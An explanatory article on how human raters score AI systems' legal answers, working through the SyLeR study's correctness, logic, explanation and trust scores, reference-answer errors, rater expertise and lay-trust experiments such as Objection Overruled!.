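# How people rate AI legal answers for correctness, logic, explanation and trust

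## The parts of a rating study, shown on one example

A rating study of legal AI is an experiment in which people score AI systems' answers to legal questions. The systems are usually large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in prose. The raters may be practising lawyers, law students or members of the public. They usually give each answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as correctness, logic, explanation and trust, and the researchers compare the systems by their average scores. Some lawyers and court staff already use such systems at work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of the judges, lawyers and other court staff who responded had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work.

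### Why legal answers have no complete key

Some legal questions have an answer key. The Colombian test collection of Manrique and colleagues includes 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option, so a program can mark them. The other 737 need free-text answers, which range from a single fact to the full analysis of a case. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading law exams and legal AI, Nagl (2026) calls an answer open-text when the writer applies law to facts in free prose and no key can list every acceptable text.

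Acceptable answers can differ in much more than wording. For example, a worker who has left a company after three years may ask whether they can sue for the social insurance premiums it never paid. One sound answer may begin with a complaint to the authorities, another with negotiation and then arbitration, and a careful lawyer may first ask for facts the worker left out. *From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts exam-style questions, which have a single correct answer, with requests for legal advice, which have several plausible answers depending on context. On contested points of law, two competent lawyers may even reach opposite results. Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weakly argued one may still earn fewer points.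 Such a solution is a defensible alternative to the reference answer, which is the answer an expert wrote or approved.

Researchers could avoid the difficulty by using only multiple-choice questions, which work fairly well for ranking systems. Across 15 models, Manrique and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between multiple-choice accuracy and the correctness of free text (1 would mean the same order). Multiple choice is less suited to measuring how correct a system's free text is. The best model chose the right option 90.5% of the time, yet no model averaged more than 0.451 out of 1 for correctness in free text. The two scales differ, so the gap is only indicative, but an experiment that Nagl cites also found a difference between formats. Help from the model GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions and not at all on essays.

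Comparing an answer with the reference word by word doesn't help much either. ROUGE is a family of measures that count the words or word sequences two texts share. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the usual measures for open-ended legal answers. Suppose the reference is "The employer must pay the missing contributions". An answer that adds "not" after "must" scores 0.93 out of 1 on single words, while "Your company owes you this money" scores 0. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a paper on a legal research system, drops ROUGE for this reason and because the version it had used favors long answers. In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared three versions of ROUGE with law experts' overall scores for case summaries and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21.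 Their sample was tiny (five pairs of scores for each of seven summarizing programs), so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### The SyLeR evaluation

That leaves human judgment. Zhang et al. (2025) provide a typical example with SyLeR, a system they built for Chinese law. Its answers follow the legal syllogism, which applies a rule of law (the major premise) to the facts of the user's case (the minor premise) to reach a conclusion. The system looks up statutes and past cases. Its model first learned the format from examples, then was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs. Here, the rewards were for premises that fit the law and the user's question, and for a good conclusion.

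For the human evaluation, Zhang et al. drew 50 questions at random from their collection of lay questions, which came from the Chinese legal-advice website Hualv through LawBench, a public test collection for Chinese law. SyLeR and three simpler systems answered the 50 questions. The simpler systems were made by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training an existing model further on example answers. Naive SFT is the plain version, RAG-SFT also uses retrieved legal documents, and CoT-SFT writes out its reasoning before the conclusion.

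Three graduate students of Chinese law, each with at least four years of legal education and some practical experience, scored the responses. For each response, they saw the question, the retrieved document, the "true answer" and the response itself, but not the name of the system that produced it. They scored the response from 1 to 5 on correctness (whether it covered the key points and matched the true answer), logic, explanation and trust. Zhang et al. then averaged the scores across raters.

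| Quality | Naive SFT | RAG-SFT | CoT-SFT | SyLeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.41 | 4.65 |
| Logic | 3.76 | 3.97 | 4.26 | 4.59 |
| Explanation | 3.37 | 3.83 | 4.12 | 4.66 |
| Trust | 3.69 | 3.88 | 4.23 | 4.72 |
| Average of the four | 3.75 | 3.97 | 4.26 | 4.66 |

The 16 means run from 3.37 to 4.72, all in the upper half of the scale, and the four systems rank in the same order in every row. SyLeR's lead over Naive SFT is 1.29 points on explanation but only 0.47 on correctness. Because the last row weighs the four qualities equally, correctness contributes about 13% of SyLeR's lead in the overall average. For someone who mainly wants to know whether the advice is right, the first row is the one to read, rather than the last.

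Zhang et al. do not report how closely the three raters agreed or how widely the scores varied. If each rater scored every response, the table summarizes 2,400 scores, and very different scores could produce the same means. A mean of 4.2 could come from three raters who each averaged 4.2, or from raters who averaged 5.0, 4.4 and 3.2. Without the spread, readers also cannot tell whether SyLeR's lead of 0.24 over CoT-SFT on correctness could be due to chance.

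The means in the table don't show how well current AI can answer legal questions, because the systems tested are old. Zhang et al. published in April 2025 and trained a Qwen2 model with seven billion parameters, a small open model from 2024. By June 2026, the leaderboard of *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation over several turns, included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The study's design is much less dated, and researchers still use similar ones.

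### The seven parts

Any study of this kind has seven parts: the questions, the material the raters see, the dimensions, the raters, the scale, the aggregation and the comparison. A different choice for any of these could have changed the SyLeR table.

The choice of questions limits what the results cover. Zhang et al. also had a collection of practitioners' questions but used none of them in the human evaluation, so the 16 mean ratings cover only advice to lay people on matters raised on one website. Manrique and colleagues, who asked legal experts to check a set of automatic scores, sampled questions across ten areas of law and several levels of difficulty.

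A reference answer and a retrieved statute save the rater much research, but they also suggest what a good answer looks like. Raters should not see who or what wrote an answer. Hiding this is called blinding, and removing the name may not be enough. In the sample that Zhang et al. print, SyLeR's response has the labels "Major premise", "Minor premise" and "Conclusion", while Naive SFT's is plain advice. A rater could probably sort the responses by system after a handful of questions, even without knowing which system the researchers had built. Manrique and colleagues went further and stripped the answers of traces that might identify the model.

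A dimension is one quality that raters score separately. It helps to have more than one because, as Hu and colleagues note, a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps. There is no standard set of dimensions. Lu and colleagues used legal soundness, reasoning and completeness, while Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) used correctness and relevance in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. A "reasoning" score in one paper and a "logic" score in another may therefore measure different things.

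Choosing raters includes deciding how many to use and what they do besides reading. Zhang et al. used three law graduates. In the Colombian study, one legal expert scored the answers with help from two students, who looked up every cited legal provision. This is slower than only reading the answers, but it can catch a false citation that looks convincing.

The scale is the set of marks a rater can give. Enguehard and colleagues note that there is no industry standard; they used marks from 1 to 5 and converted them to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. German law examiners use 0 to 18 points. Aggregation combines the individual marks into a result. Zhang et al. averaged first over the raters and then over the four dimensions. Yes-or-no judgments can instead be combined by majority vote. Nagl describes a test of legal research that used the majority verdict of three attorneys as the standard.

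The last part is the comparison. In Zhang et al., the raters gave absolute scores, which are numbers for one answer on its own, and the researchers compared the means. They could have asked for pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The choice of which answers to score also matters. The raters could see the "true answers" but did not score them, so the table has no human benchmark, and we can't tell whether a correctness mean of 4.65 is better or worse than what a lawyer's answers would have earned from the same three people.

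### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which the scores would stay the same if other raters judged the same answers, or if the same raters judged them again on another day. Validity is the degree to which the scores measure what the researchers claim. According to Nagl, a valid score for a legal answer reflects legal skill, such as finding the issues, stating the rules and applying them to the facts, and does not change with the answer's length, its style or who grades it.

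Nagl reports a German experiment in which grading was unreliable. Fifteen or sixteen correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners. All had the model solution, but no scheme that assigned points to its steps. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale. A candidate's grade thus depended heavily on who graded the script, though nothing suggests that the correctors were judging the wrong thing, since they read legal case solutions and graded them as such. A grade that varies this much also cannot accurately measure any single script, however sensible the criteria.

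Scores can be consistent and still be invalid. Manrique and colleagues used language models instead of people to score 11,055 free-text answers, an arrangement known as an LLM judge. One score was for relevance, meaning how directly the answer addressed the question, and another was for agreement with an expert's reference answer. The two scores had a correlation of 0.08, close to none. Qwen2.5 72B ranked first of 15 models on relevance and twelfth on correctness. The relevance score may be a fair measure of relevance, and running it again might well rank the models in the same order, but it would be an invalid measure of legal quality.

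A bad reference answer can put human raters in the same position. Lu and colleagues checked the reference answers to the 500 legal-advice questions in LawBench and found legal or factual errors in 340 of them. For example, a contract that the owners' committee lawfully signs with a property manager binds every owner in the building, but according to one reference answer, all the owners must sign it. Three raters who check how closely a response matches that reference answer would agree with one another, and would all mark down a response that got the law right.

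This matters for the SyLeR table because its lay questions and "true answers" came from LawBench. If the references for the 50 questions were faulty at the same rate, about 34 would be faulty. The real number may be lower, because Lu and colleagues also corrected answers that were only incomplete or out of date, and Zhang et al. may have drawn questions with better answers. The law graduates may also have noticed the worst errors and ignored them. But the definition of correctness they used called for a close match to the true answer and had no rule for a "true answer" that was false.

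## What correctness, logic, explanation and trust each measure

In *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had raters evaluate SyLeR using one or two questions each for correctness, logic, explanation and trust. They defined correctness in a way that makes its ratings unreliable when the reference answer gets the law wrong. The questions for each dimension also cover qualities that don't always occur together, so a rater may have to combine a strength and a weakness in one score.

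An invented case helps show how the four measures differ. Section 12 of a country's Tenancy Act bars landlords from charging tenants for ordinary wear, and section 21 covers repairs during the tenancy. A tenant moving out after six years asks whether the landlord can keep part of the deposit because the paint has faded. The expert's reference answer is "No. Faded paint is ordinary wear, and section 12 bars deductions for it. If your landlord refuses to pay, you can apply to the tenancy tribunal within one year."

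An AI system answers: "No, your landlord cannot do this. Section 21 of the Tenancy Act bars landlords from charging tenants for ordinary wear. Paint that has faded over six years is ordinary wear, so your landlord may not deduct anything for it. Write to your landlord today, cite section 21 and demand the money within 14 days." This answer reaches the right result in a confident tone but cites the wrong statute.

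### Correctness

Zhang and colleagues define a correct response as one that fully addresses the key points of the question and closely matches the true answer. One rater could give the tenancy answer a 4 because it agrees with the reference on the main point, while another could give it a 2 because it cites the wrong section and leaves out the tribunal and the time limit. Both ratings fit the definition because it does not separate reaching the right result, citing the right authority, being complete and matching one reference answer.

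Scoring an answer's result and its authority separately can change what a study finds. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. It scored accuracy separately from "authoritativeness", the quality of the cited sources. When the products gave an answer, the three specialist legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but averaged 6 points higher on authoritativeness. A single correctness score would have obscured that the products were equally accurate but differed in the quality of their sources. The products date from July 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

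An incomplete answer can score far lower than its result alone would earn. In the Vals AI study, the lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products but more answers with partial credit. Overall, the lawyers scored 69% and the four AI products scored 74% to 78%. Vals AI attributes the partial credit to the lawyers' shorter answers, which did not always contain every element of the reference answer. On one question, about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations, the lawyers scored 18% and the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers had covered the statutory definition and one ruling that was not a strong authority, but had not explained the exceptions.

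A correct answer can also be marked down for differing from the reference. Another question in that study was how many US states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer described the law as of March 2025 and listed three states, with a note that Colorado's program would end on July 1. When the products were tested in July, ChatGPT correctly found two states with laws in effect, but a rater who only compared the texts would have seen a missing state. Vals AI reduced this risk by letting its evaluators depart from a reference answer that had minor errors or was less complete than the response.

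Raters also need different knowledge to judge each of the four qualities. To judge the result, they must know the law in force in the user's jurisdiction. To judge the authority, they usually have to look up the statute. To judge completeness, they must know what the user needs to know next. Judging closeness to the reference takes careful reading but no legal knowledge, so it is the easiest quality to score and the least useful when the reference is bad.

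A more precise set of questions would leave out closeness and ask about the rest separately. Raters would be asked whether a competent lawyer could defend the conclusion on these facts under current law, whether each cited provision exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and what the person needs to know that the answer leaves out. For the tenancy answer, they would reply that the conclusion is defensible, that not every citation passes, and that the answer omits the tribunal and its one-year limit. Those replies are more useful to a developer or a client than a score of 3 out of 5.

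### Defensible alternatives

For the question about the result, raters judge whether a lawyer could defend it, because on contested points their own view is not the only acceptable one. German examination law has addressed this issue in some detail. Rozek (2023) recounts in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* that the Federal Administrative Court used to let examiners decide whether a candidate's answer was right. Judges intervened only if the examiner's view was plainly untenable, so an examiner could fail a candidate for a respectable minority opinion.

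The Federal Constitutional Court ended this in 1991 for exams that control entry to a profession. It reasoned from the freedom to choose an occupation. The state may use an exam to keep out people who lack the minimum competence, but someone who argues a tenable view well has not shown that they lack it. Where a question allows different views, the candidate therefore has an *Antwortspielraum* (latitude in answering), so examiners may not mark defensible solutions wrong. Courts check whether examiners have followed this rule, with the help of experts if necessary.

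The rule has limits. Rozek notes that a candidate can take a defensible minority view but argue or apply it badly. Examiners also keep discretion over how difficult the task is, how persuasive and well organized the arguments are, and how much weight to give an error.

VG Würzburg's *Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2020), an administrative court decision, shows how much this leaves to examiners. A candidate had received 3 points in each of the six papers of the first state law exam, failed it for good and sued. She argued, among other things, that some of her solutions were defensible. The court dismissed the claim and held that a candidate must support such an assertion with specifics. In a paper on tenancy law, she had left out a provision on unjust enrichment because she considered it irrelevant. The examiners had expected her to discuss it, and the court held that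 examiners decide which issues a task requires.

This law does not bind researchers who rate AI answers, but they can borrow its distinction between whether a position is tenable, which is a yes-or-no question, and how well the answer argues for it, which is a matter of degree. A rater should accept a tenable position even if they would have decided the case the other way. Judging whether a position is tenable is demanding because the rater must know the range of respectable opinion on the point as well as their own view. Researchers can list known alternatives next to the reference answer and ask raters to flag any that are missing.

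Even then, completeness is hard to score, because a different path may contain fewer steps. In Nagl's example, issue A is worth four points and decides whether issue B, worth six, arises. A candidate who defensibly answers no on A never reaches B. If the examiner marks the answer out of ten, the candidate loses six points for a legally defensible choice. If the examiner marks it out of four and scales up, a much shorter answer can earn full marks. Nagl leaves it to the examiner to set a rule for each task. A rater using a scale from 1 to 5 has the same problem, usually without a rule, and readers can't tell from the score how the rater resolved it.

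### Logic

Zhang and colleagues measured logic by asking whether the response shows clear and reasonable reasoning, free of contradictions and gaps, and whether it aligns with legal reasoning. That wording leaves open whether a false statement of law makes an answer illogical.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The tenancy answer is valid because, if section 21 bars charges for ordinary wear and the faded paint is ordinary wear, the landlord may not charge for it. The answer is unsound because section 21 contains no such rule.

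An answer can also be correct when its logic is faulty. Suppose an AI tells a tenant, "Section 12 bars charges for ordinary wear. Your faded paint is ordinary wear. Your landlord must therefore return the whole deposit." Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow, since the tenant may also have broken a window. If there is no other damage, the answer is right by luck. A study that scores only results would give it full marks, even though the same system would mislead a tenant who had broken a window.

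If raters lower the logic score whenever a premise is false, the system loses points twice for one error, first on correctness and again on logic. German examination law has a rule against this too. Nagl describes the follow-on error as a step that is wrong only because of an earlier decision. Examiners judge that step against the candidate's own decision and may not penalize the original mistake again. Raters can apply the same rule by asking whether the conclusion would follow if everything the answer states about the law and the facts were true, or whether a step is missing. By this test, the tenancy answer would get full marks for logic and lose its points on authority.

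A careful reader can find contradictions without knowing much law, but gaps in the reasoning are harder to find. If section 12 applied only to written leases, the tenancy answer would have skipped a condition, and only someone who knew the section would notice. Some legal steps are also judgments rather than deductions. Deciding whether six years of fading counts as "ordinary" wear, for example, means judging how well the word fits the facts. A rater assessing that step is weighing how persuasive the argument is, and two competent people may weigh it differently.

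Raters may also reward an answer for merely looking logical. SyLeR's training did this to some extent. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues give, a response earned nothing if it lacked the format of major premise, minor premise and conclusion. Otherwise, the formula scored each part by its similarity to another text, such as the true answer, and no term measured whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The system may well have learned to reason validly anyway, since good conclusions often come with good arguments. But a rater who sees the three labels in the right order should still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

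### Explanation

Zhang and colleagues used a single explanation score to measure both whether the response reasonably applies the retrieved document and whether it helps the user understand how the conclusion was reached.

The question about the document favors systems that learned from retrieved documents, and Naive SFT was the only one of the four that did not. It ranked last on explanation, which matters to a user who wants to see sources, but the ranking partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues built the systems.

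A response can also make good use of a retrieved document that is the wrong one for the case. For each question, SyLeR retrieves the one statute with the most similar text, along with three past cases. For a question about paint and a landlord, it might well retrieve the section on repairs. A response that applied that section carefully would deserve a high score for its use of the retrieved document, but it would give the tenant the wrong law. Raters therefore need to know whether they are judging how well a response uses the document they see or how well it uses the law that governs the case.

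Understandability depends on the reader. A law graduate can judge whether an explanation is clear to a law graduate, but can only guess whether a tenant would follow it. A more direct test would be to have tenants read the answer, then ask them why the landlord may not deduct anything and which facts would change that. The tenancy answer would probably do well, because it states the rule and its application in one plain sentence each.

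A third quality is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes how the system actually arrived at its answer. Raters can't judge this from the text alone, because a model can produce a persuasive justification for a conclusion it reached in some other way. SyLeR's training data are a reason to consider this possibility. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten lines of reasoning for each training question, working backward from the retrieved documents and the known answer. Before reinforcement learning began, SyLeR learned from these texts, which justify a given answer but don't record how anyone first found it.

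This doesn't prove that SyLeR's explanations are unfaithful. To find out, researchers would have to experiment on the system, for example by removing the statute from its input or replacing it with a different one. If the conclusion stays the same while the explanation still relies on the missing statute, the explanation is probably not the real reason. A human rating study should ask whether the cited provision contains what the answer attributes to it, rather than ask about faithfulness. The tenancy answer fails that test regardless of how clear it is.

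### Trust

Trust has the loosest definition of the four, and it doesn't require the answer to be correct. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the response inspires enough trust, including through legal knowledge and cases that show a high level of professionalism, and whether it leaves the user with "a sense of trustworthiness".

A rater can report after one reading whether an answer seems professional. The tenancy answer does, because it opens with a clear "No", names a statute and sets a deadline. Willingness to act is different, because a person may admire an answer and still call a lawyer before sending the letter. Only the people who would have to act can report it, and they could be asked whether they would send the letter without checking further.

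Warranted trust is trust that matches how often the system is right, so no rater can judge it from a single answer. Suppose a system answers 100 questions without any sign of doubt and gets 70 right. If raters give both the right and the wrong answers a mean trust score of 4.5, the score does not help a user tell the 70 from the 30. Researchers who have scored correctness separately can check for this without collecting new ratings, by comparing the trust scores of correct and incorrect answers. Hu and colleagues also include freedom from unfair bias and robustness to changed or hostile inputs in trustworthiness. One good response reveals little about these either, because they are properties of a system over many answers.

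A confident wrong answer can score high because a language model can easily produce technical terms, citations and a firm tone whether or not it has the law right. In research that Nagl cites, human graders' marks rose with the amount of legal jargon. Nagl also reports a Polish case in which a language model graded three AI-written judgments for the entrance exam of the public-procurement appeals board. Using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. Since the lenient grader was a language model and the human experts caught the errors, the case is mainly a warning about automated scoring, but it also shows that a text can satisfy most of a list of criteria and still be worthless as a legal decision.

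The raters in the SyLeR study could see the true answer, so they could refuse to trust a response that contradicted it. This makes their trust scores harder to interpret, because users don't have the true answer. The scores also partly repeat the correctness ratings, unless the raters ignored the true answer and scored style instead.

The tenancy answer shows why even a correct result may not deserve much trust. The tenant sends the letter, and the landlord's lawyer replies, accurately, that section 21 is about repairs. The tenant may then drop a good claim or miss the one-year limit, which the answer omitted.

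### The criteria of Stanford Law School and Vals AI

Other evaluators have divided answer quality into different categories. Stanford Law School has published 24 criteria for answers to people's legal questions, in six groups: presentation, content coverage, content quality, sources, informed usage and equity. It wrote them with the public in mind, whereas Vals AI asked whether a lawyer could pass the answer on to a colleague or client.

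| Quality | Zhang and colleagues | Vals AI | Stanford Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | Part of correctness | Accuracy (50%) | No misrepresentation of law, procedure or paperwork |
| Right authority | Touched on in explanation and trust | Authoritativeness (40%) | Presence of citations to primary law |
| Completeness | Part of correctness | Part of accuracy | Robustness, plus most coverage criteria |
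| Valid steps | Logic | No separate criterion | No separate criterion |
| Clarity to the reader | Part of explanation | Appropriateness (10%) | Plain language and visual design |
| Willingness to act | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Empowerment |
| Warning of possible errors | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Two informed-usage criteria |

Stanford Law School separates what an answer contains from whether it is true. Its coverage criteria do not involve accuracy, so a person or program trained to recognize types of content can apply them. The tenancy answer would get credit for stating the law and citing a primary source, but lose credit for misrepresenting the law. One coverage criterion rewards a response for drawing out missing facts, such as where the user lives. A rater looking for a close match to a "true answer" would probably mark that response down.

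The Stanford list also replaces the vague idea of trust with things a rater can observe. Empowerment covers language that makes people more likely to deal with their problem. The informed-usage criteria call for a warning about possible mistakes and advice to consult a local lawyer. The tenancy answer has plenty of empowering language but neither the warning nor the advice. Under the SyLeR definition, adding them might even lower its trust score, because they make an answer sound less certain.

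Some of the criteria don't fit a blind rating of single answers. Three concern the organization behind an answer, such as whether legal experts run it, and Stanford Law School describes these as a proxy for quality. Raters who don't know where an answer came from often can't apply them. The equity criterion requires the same level of detail whatever the identity of the person asking, so a rater would need to compare answers given to different people who asked the same question.

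Vals AI has only three criteria, but it describes in words what earns each point. Accuracy and authoritativeness run from 0 to 3, and appropriateness from 0 to 2. For accuracy, a response with the right conclusion but some errors gets 2 points if it is still reliable as a whole and 1 point if it is not. A substantively wrong response gets 0. Even with these descriptions, some scores are unclear. On a question about campaign contribution limits, ChatGPT did not attempt an answer and sent the user to official websites, but the evaluators gave it half a point on average, and Vals AI could not explain why.

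The weights matter as much as the descriptions. If the points for each criterion count as a share of its maximum, an accuracy rating of 2 gives the tenancy answer 33 of the 50 percentage points for accuracy, and a rating of 1 gives it 17. The answer gets nothing for authoritativeness, because section 21 does not support it, and up to 10 points for appropriateness. Its total is therefore at most 43% with an accuracy rating of 2, or 27% with a rating of 1.

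An answer might instead cite the correct section but misread it: "Yes. Under section 12, your landlord may charge you for wear after five years." It would get 0 for accuracy. But Vals AI gives full marks for authoritativeness when the citations include those in the reference answer, so this answer could earn 40 points for authoritativeness and 10 for its clear style. The wrong advice would then score 50%, while the right advice would score at most 43%. A strict evaluator might refuse the 40 points, because the criterion also calls for sources that support the statements. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting accuracy on its own, as Vals AI does alongside its weighted average, or by capping the total for any answer whose result is wrong.

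## Who rates, and what lawyers, law students and lay people can judge

Good criteria only help if the raters can apply them. The choice of raters therefore limits which dimensions a study can measure.

### Jurisdiction, practice area, time and sources

Lawyers know the law of a particular place at a particular time. Tenancy law differs between England and Scotland, so a London solicitor may be a poor judge of advice to a tenant in Edinburgh. A lawyer's knowledge can also go out of date. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) describes an Indian dispute over a 2018 amendment on specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to older contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. A rater who last studied the point in 2023 might approve an AI answer that presents the 2022 ruling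 as settled law.

Knowledge of the practice area helps most with noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked four attorneys (one in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury) to each review ten chatbot conversations in their own field. The personal injury reviews showed that chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries. A lawyer has to ask, because clients tend to talk about broken bones and whatever else seems most serious to them.

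In the foreclosure conversations, users wanted to stop a forced sale of their home. Chatbots including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would first have asked about the owners' finances and whether a delay would help them. A tax lawyer could have checked every citation in these answers without noticing that both questions were missing. Some of the other advice described the law accurately but ignored the current risks of dealing with the authorities, which a rater can't learn about from statutes.

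These reviews are comments from one or two people per field, so they can't show how much specialists agree. The attorneys also saw the researchers' labels next to each conversation, which may have influenced them.

Even the right specialist needs time to judge an answer. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), the expert whose work was compared with AI output had six hours for each task. A rater with ten minutes can't repeat that research and will have to rely partly on how plausible the answer seems. Checking citations alone can take days. If each of the 200 responses in the SyLeR study cited two provisions, and each provision took three minutes to look up, the lookups would take a rater 20 hours, or somewhat less if responses to the same question cited the same law.

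Raters also need the right sources. South Korea split its national fire safety code in two in 2022, and *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial search engines often rank pages with the old code highest. A rater who relies on a search engine instead of the official database, which has the current rule, could mark a correct answer wrong.

### Law students

Law students are usually cheaper and easier to recruit than lawyers. They can follow a legal argument, look up a provision and compare a response with a reference answer. Few have advised clients, so they are less likely than lawyers to notice when the user should have been asked for another fact.

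Law students may not check citations unless they are told to. John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students how often they compare AI citations with a reliable database. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, while those who never had averaged 2.8. These figures are self-reported, come from a convenience sample and describe everyday use rather than rating. They still suggest that a student who has never come across a fake citation may accept one without checking. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking on the rating form whether the rater opened the source for each citation.

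### The experiments in *Objection Overruled!*

Lay raters have no legal training, but they are the people who would act on much of the advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) compared lay people's reactions to legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. The paper was posted in September 2024 and published in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Its three experiments had 288 participants in total, all aged 18 to 60, living in the UK and fluent in English.

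The researchers worked with legal professionals to write 18 problems based on real questions from a Reddit forum, with six each in traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, gave short advice on every problem, and three lawyers each did the same for one field. One of the lawyers was also an author of the paper, but none of the three had seen ChatGPT's answers.

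In the first experiment, 100 people each read all 18 problems with one answer to each, nine from ChatGPT and nine from a lawyer. They rated how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer's advice, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Half saw a label above each answer identifying its source as a lawyer or a large language model. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

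| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT mean | Lawyers' mean | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average difference between a participant's two mean ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 implies that about 71% of participants gave ChatGPT the higher mean rating, and 0.37 implies about 64%. Both results with hidden sources were statistically significant, though the gap was only about half as large in the second experiment, and the result with the sources shown was not significant. All six means are close to 7, so participants were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice.

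There is only weak evidence that showing the source changed the gap. The p-value was 0.04, but the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't (Bayes factor 1.58).

In the third experiment, 110 new participants read the same problems and rated each answer, without being told its source, from 1 (definitely written by a language model) to 6 (definitely written by a lawyer). Schneiders and colleagues found a 59% chance that a participant would rank a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one from ChatGPT, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants clearly beat chance, consistent with the claim in the paper's full title that lay people can distinguish the two, but they would still get about four pairs in ten wrong.

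The study used only one lawyer per field, so the lawyers' scores partly reflect three people's writing habits. The statistical tests account for chance in who took part, but not in which problems or lawyers the researchers chose. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words against 170) and scored as harder to read on a standard index, so participants might have preferred the shorter answers or mistaken difficult language for expertise. The task also differed from real legal advice, because lawyers rarely give clients a one-paragraph summary and the participants were only imagining the problems.

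A smaller flaw is that three of ChatGPT's answers in the first two experiments had openings such as "As a lawyer", so some participants who weren't told the source may have thought a lawyer had written them. The researchers removed these openings before the third experiment. In the second experiment, they recruited 29 people beyond the planned 50 to balance the numbers of men and women.

No other team appears to have replicated this work with a newer model. Schneiders leads the research project REGALS (*Responsible Employment of Generative AI for Legal Services*), which plans to assess the legal soundness of AI advice and test trust among both lay people and legal experts. The project's website has no results on either. *A survey of lay people’s willingness to generate legal advice* (Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the project, asked whether people would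 seek legal advice from AI. Schneiders and colleagues report that 45% thought they were likely to, ranging from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law.

### Why willingness to act does not measure soundness

Schneiders and colleagues studied whether people would act on the advice, so they did not check whether it was right. In one traffic problem, a user's father has received a ticket under section 5 of what the user calls the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed that this meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which it is an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. ChatGPT repeated the user's name for the law and described the different offence of causing unnecessary obstruction. A participant could feel confident in either answer, but would need the statute to find out which one described the right offence.

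*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did vary accuracy, though for medical answers. Four physicians assessed answers from GPT-3, a model from 2020, and the researchers chose 30 that the physicians considered accurate and 30 that they considered doubtful or wrong. In one experiment, 96 lay people rated a selection of these and of doctors' answers without knowing the sources. Mean trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors'. Trust in the accurate and inaccurate AI answers thus differed by only 0.2 points, and participants judged the inaccurate ones valid 87% of the time. Results might differ for legal answers, but lay readers also have difficulty judging whether legal advice is accurate.

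Style can change lay ratings even when the content stays the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people judged advice that had the same facts, figures, recommendations and core reasoning but was written in different styles. They rated the style of a certified financial planner above that of an AI assistant on 9 of 10 outcomes, and on 8 of 10 when there was no source label. But in *Objection Overruled!*, ChatGPT came out ahead of the experts. Lay people probably respond to how the particular text is written, rather than having a fixed preference for AI or for experts.

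People without legal knowledge may not suspect a problem with legal information. *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026) interviewed people in China who look for legal information on video platforms. Most of the lay interviewees had never noticed anything wrong with its quality, while those who knew more about law were worried about it. Lawyers can tell when a clearly written answer is weak in substance. In *The LinksAI English law benchmark* (2023), the law firm Linklaters gave AI answers 1.4 out of 2 for clarity but only 1.3 out of 5 for substance and 0.8 out of 3 for citations. A lay rater could have judged only the clarity of those answers, which came from models that are now long out of date.

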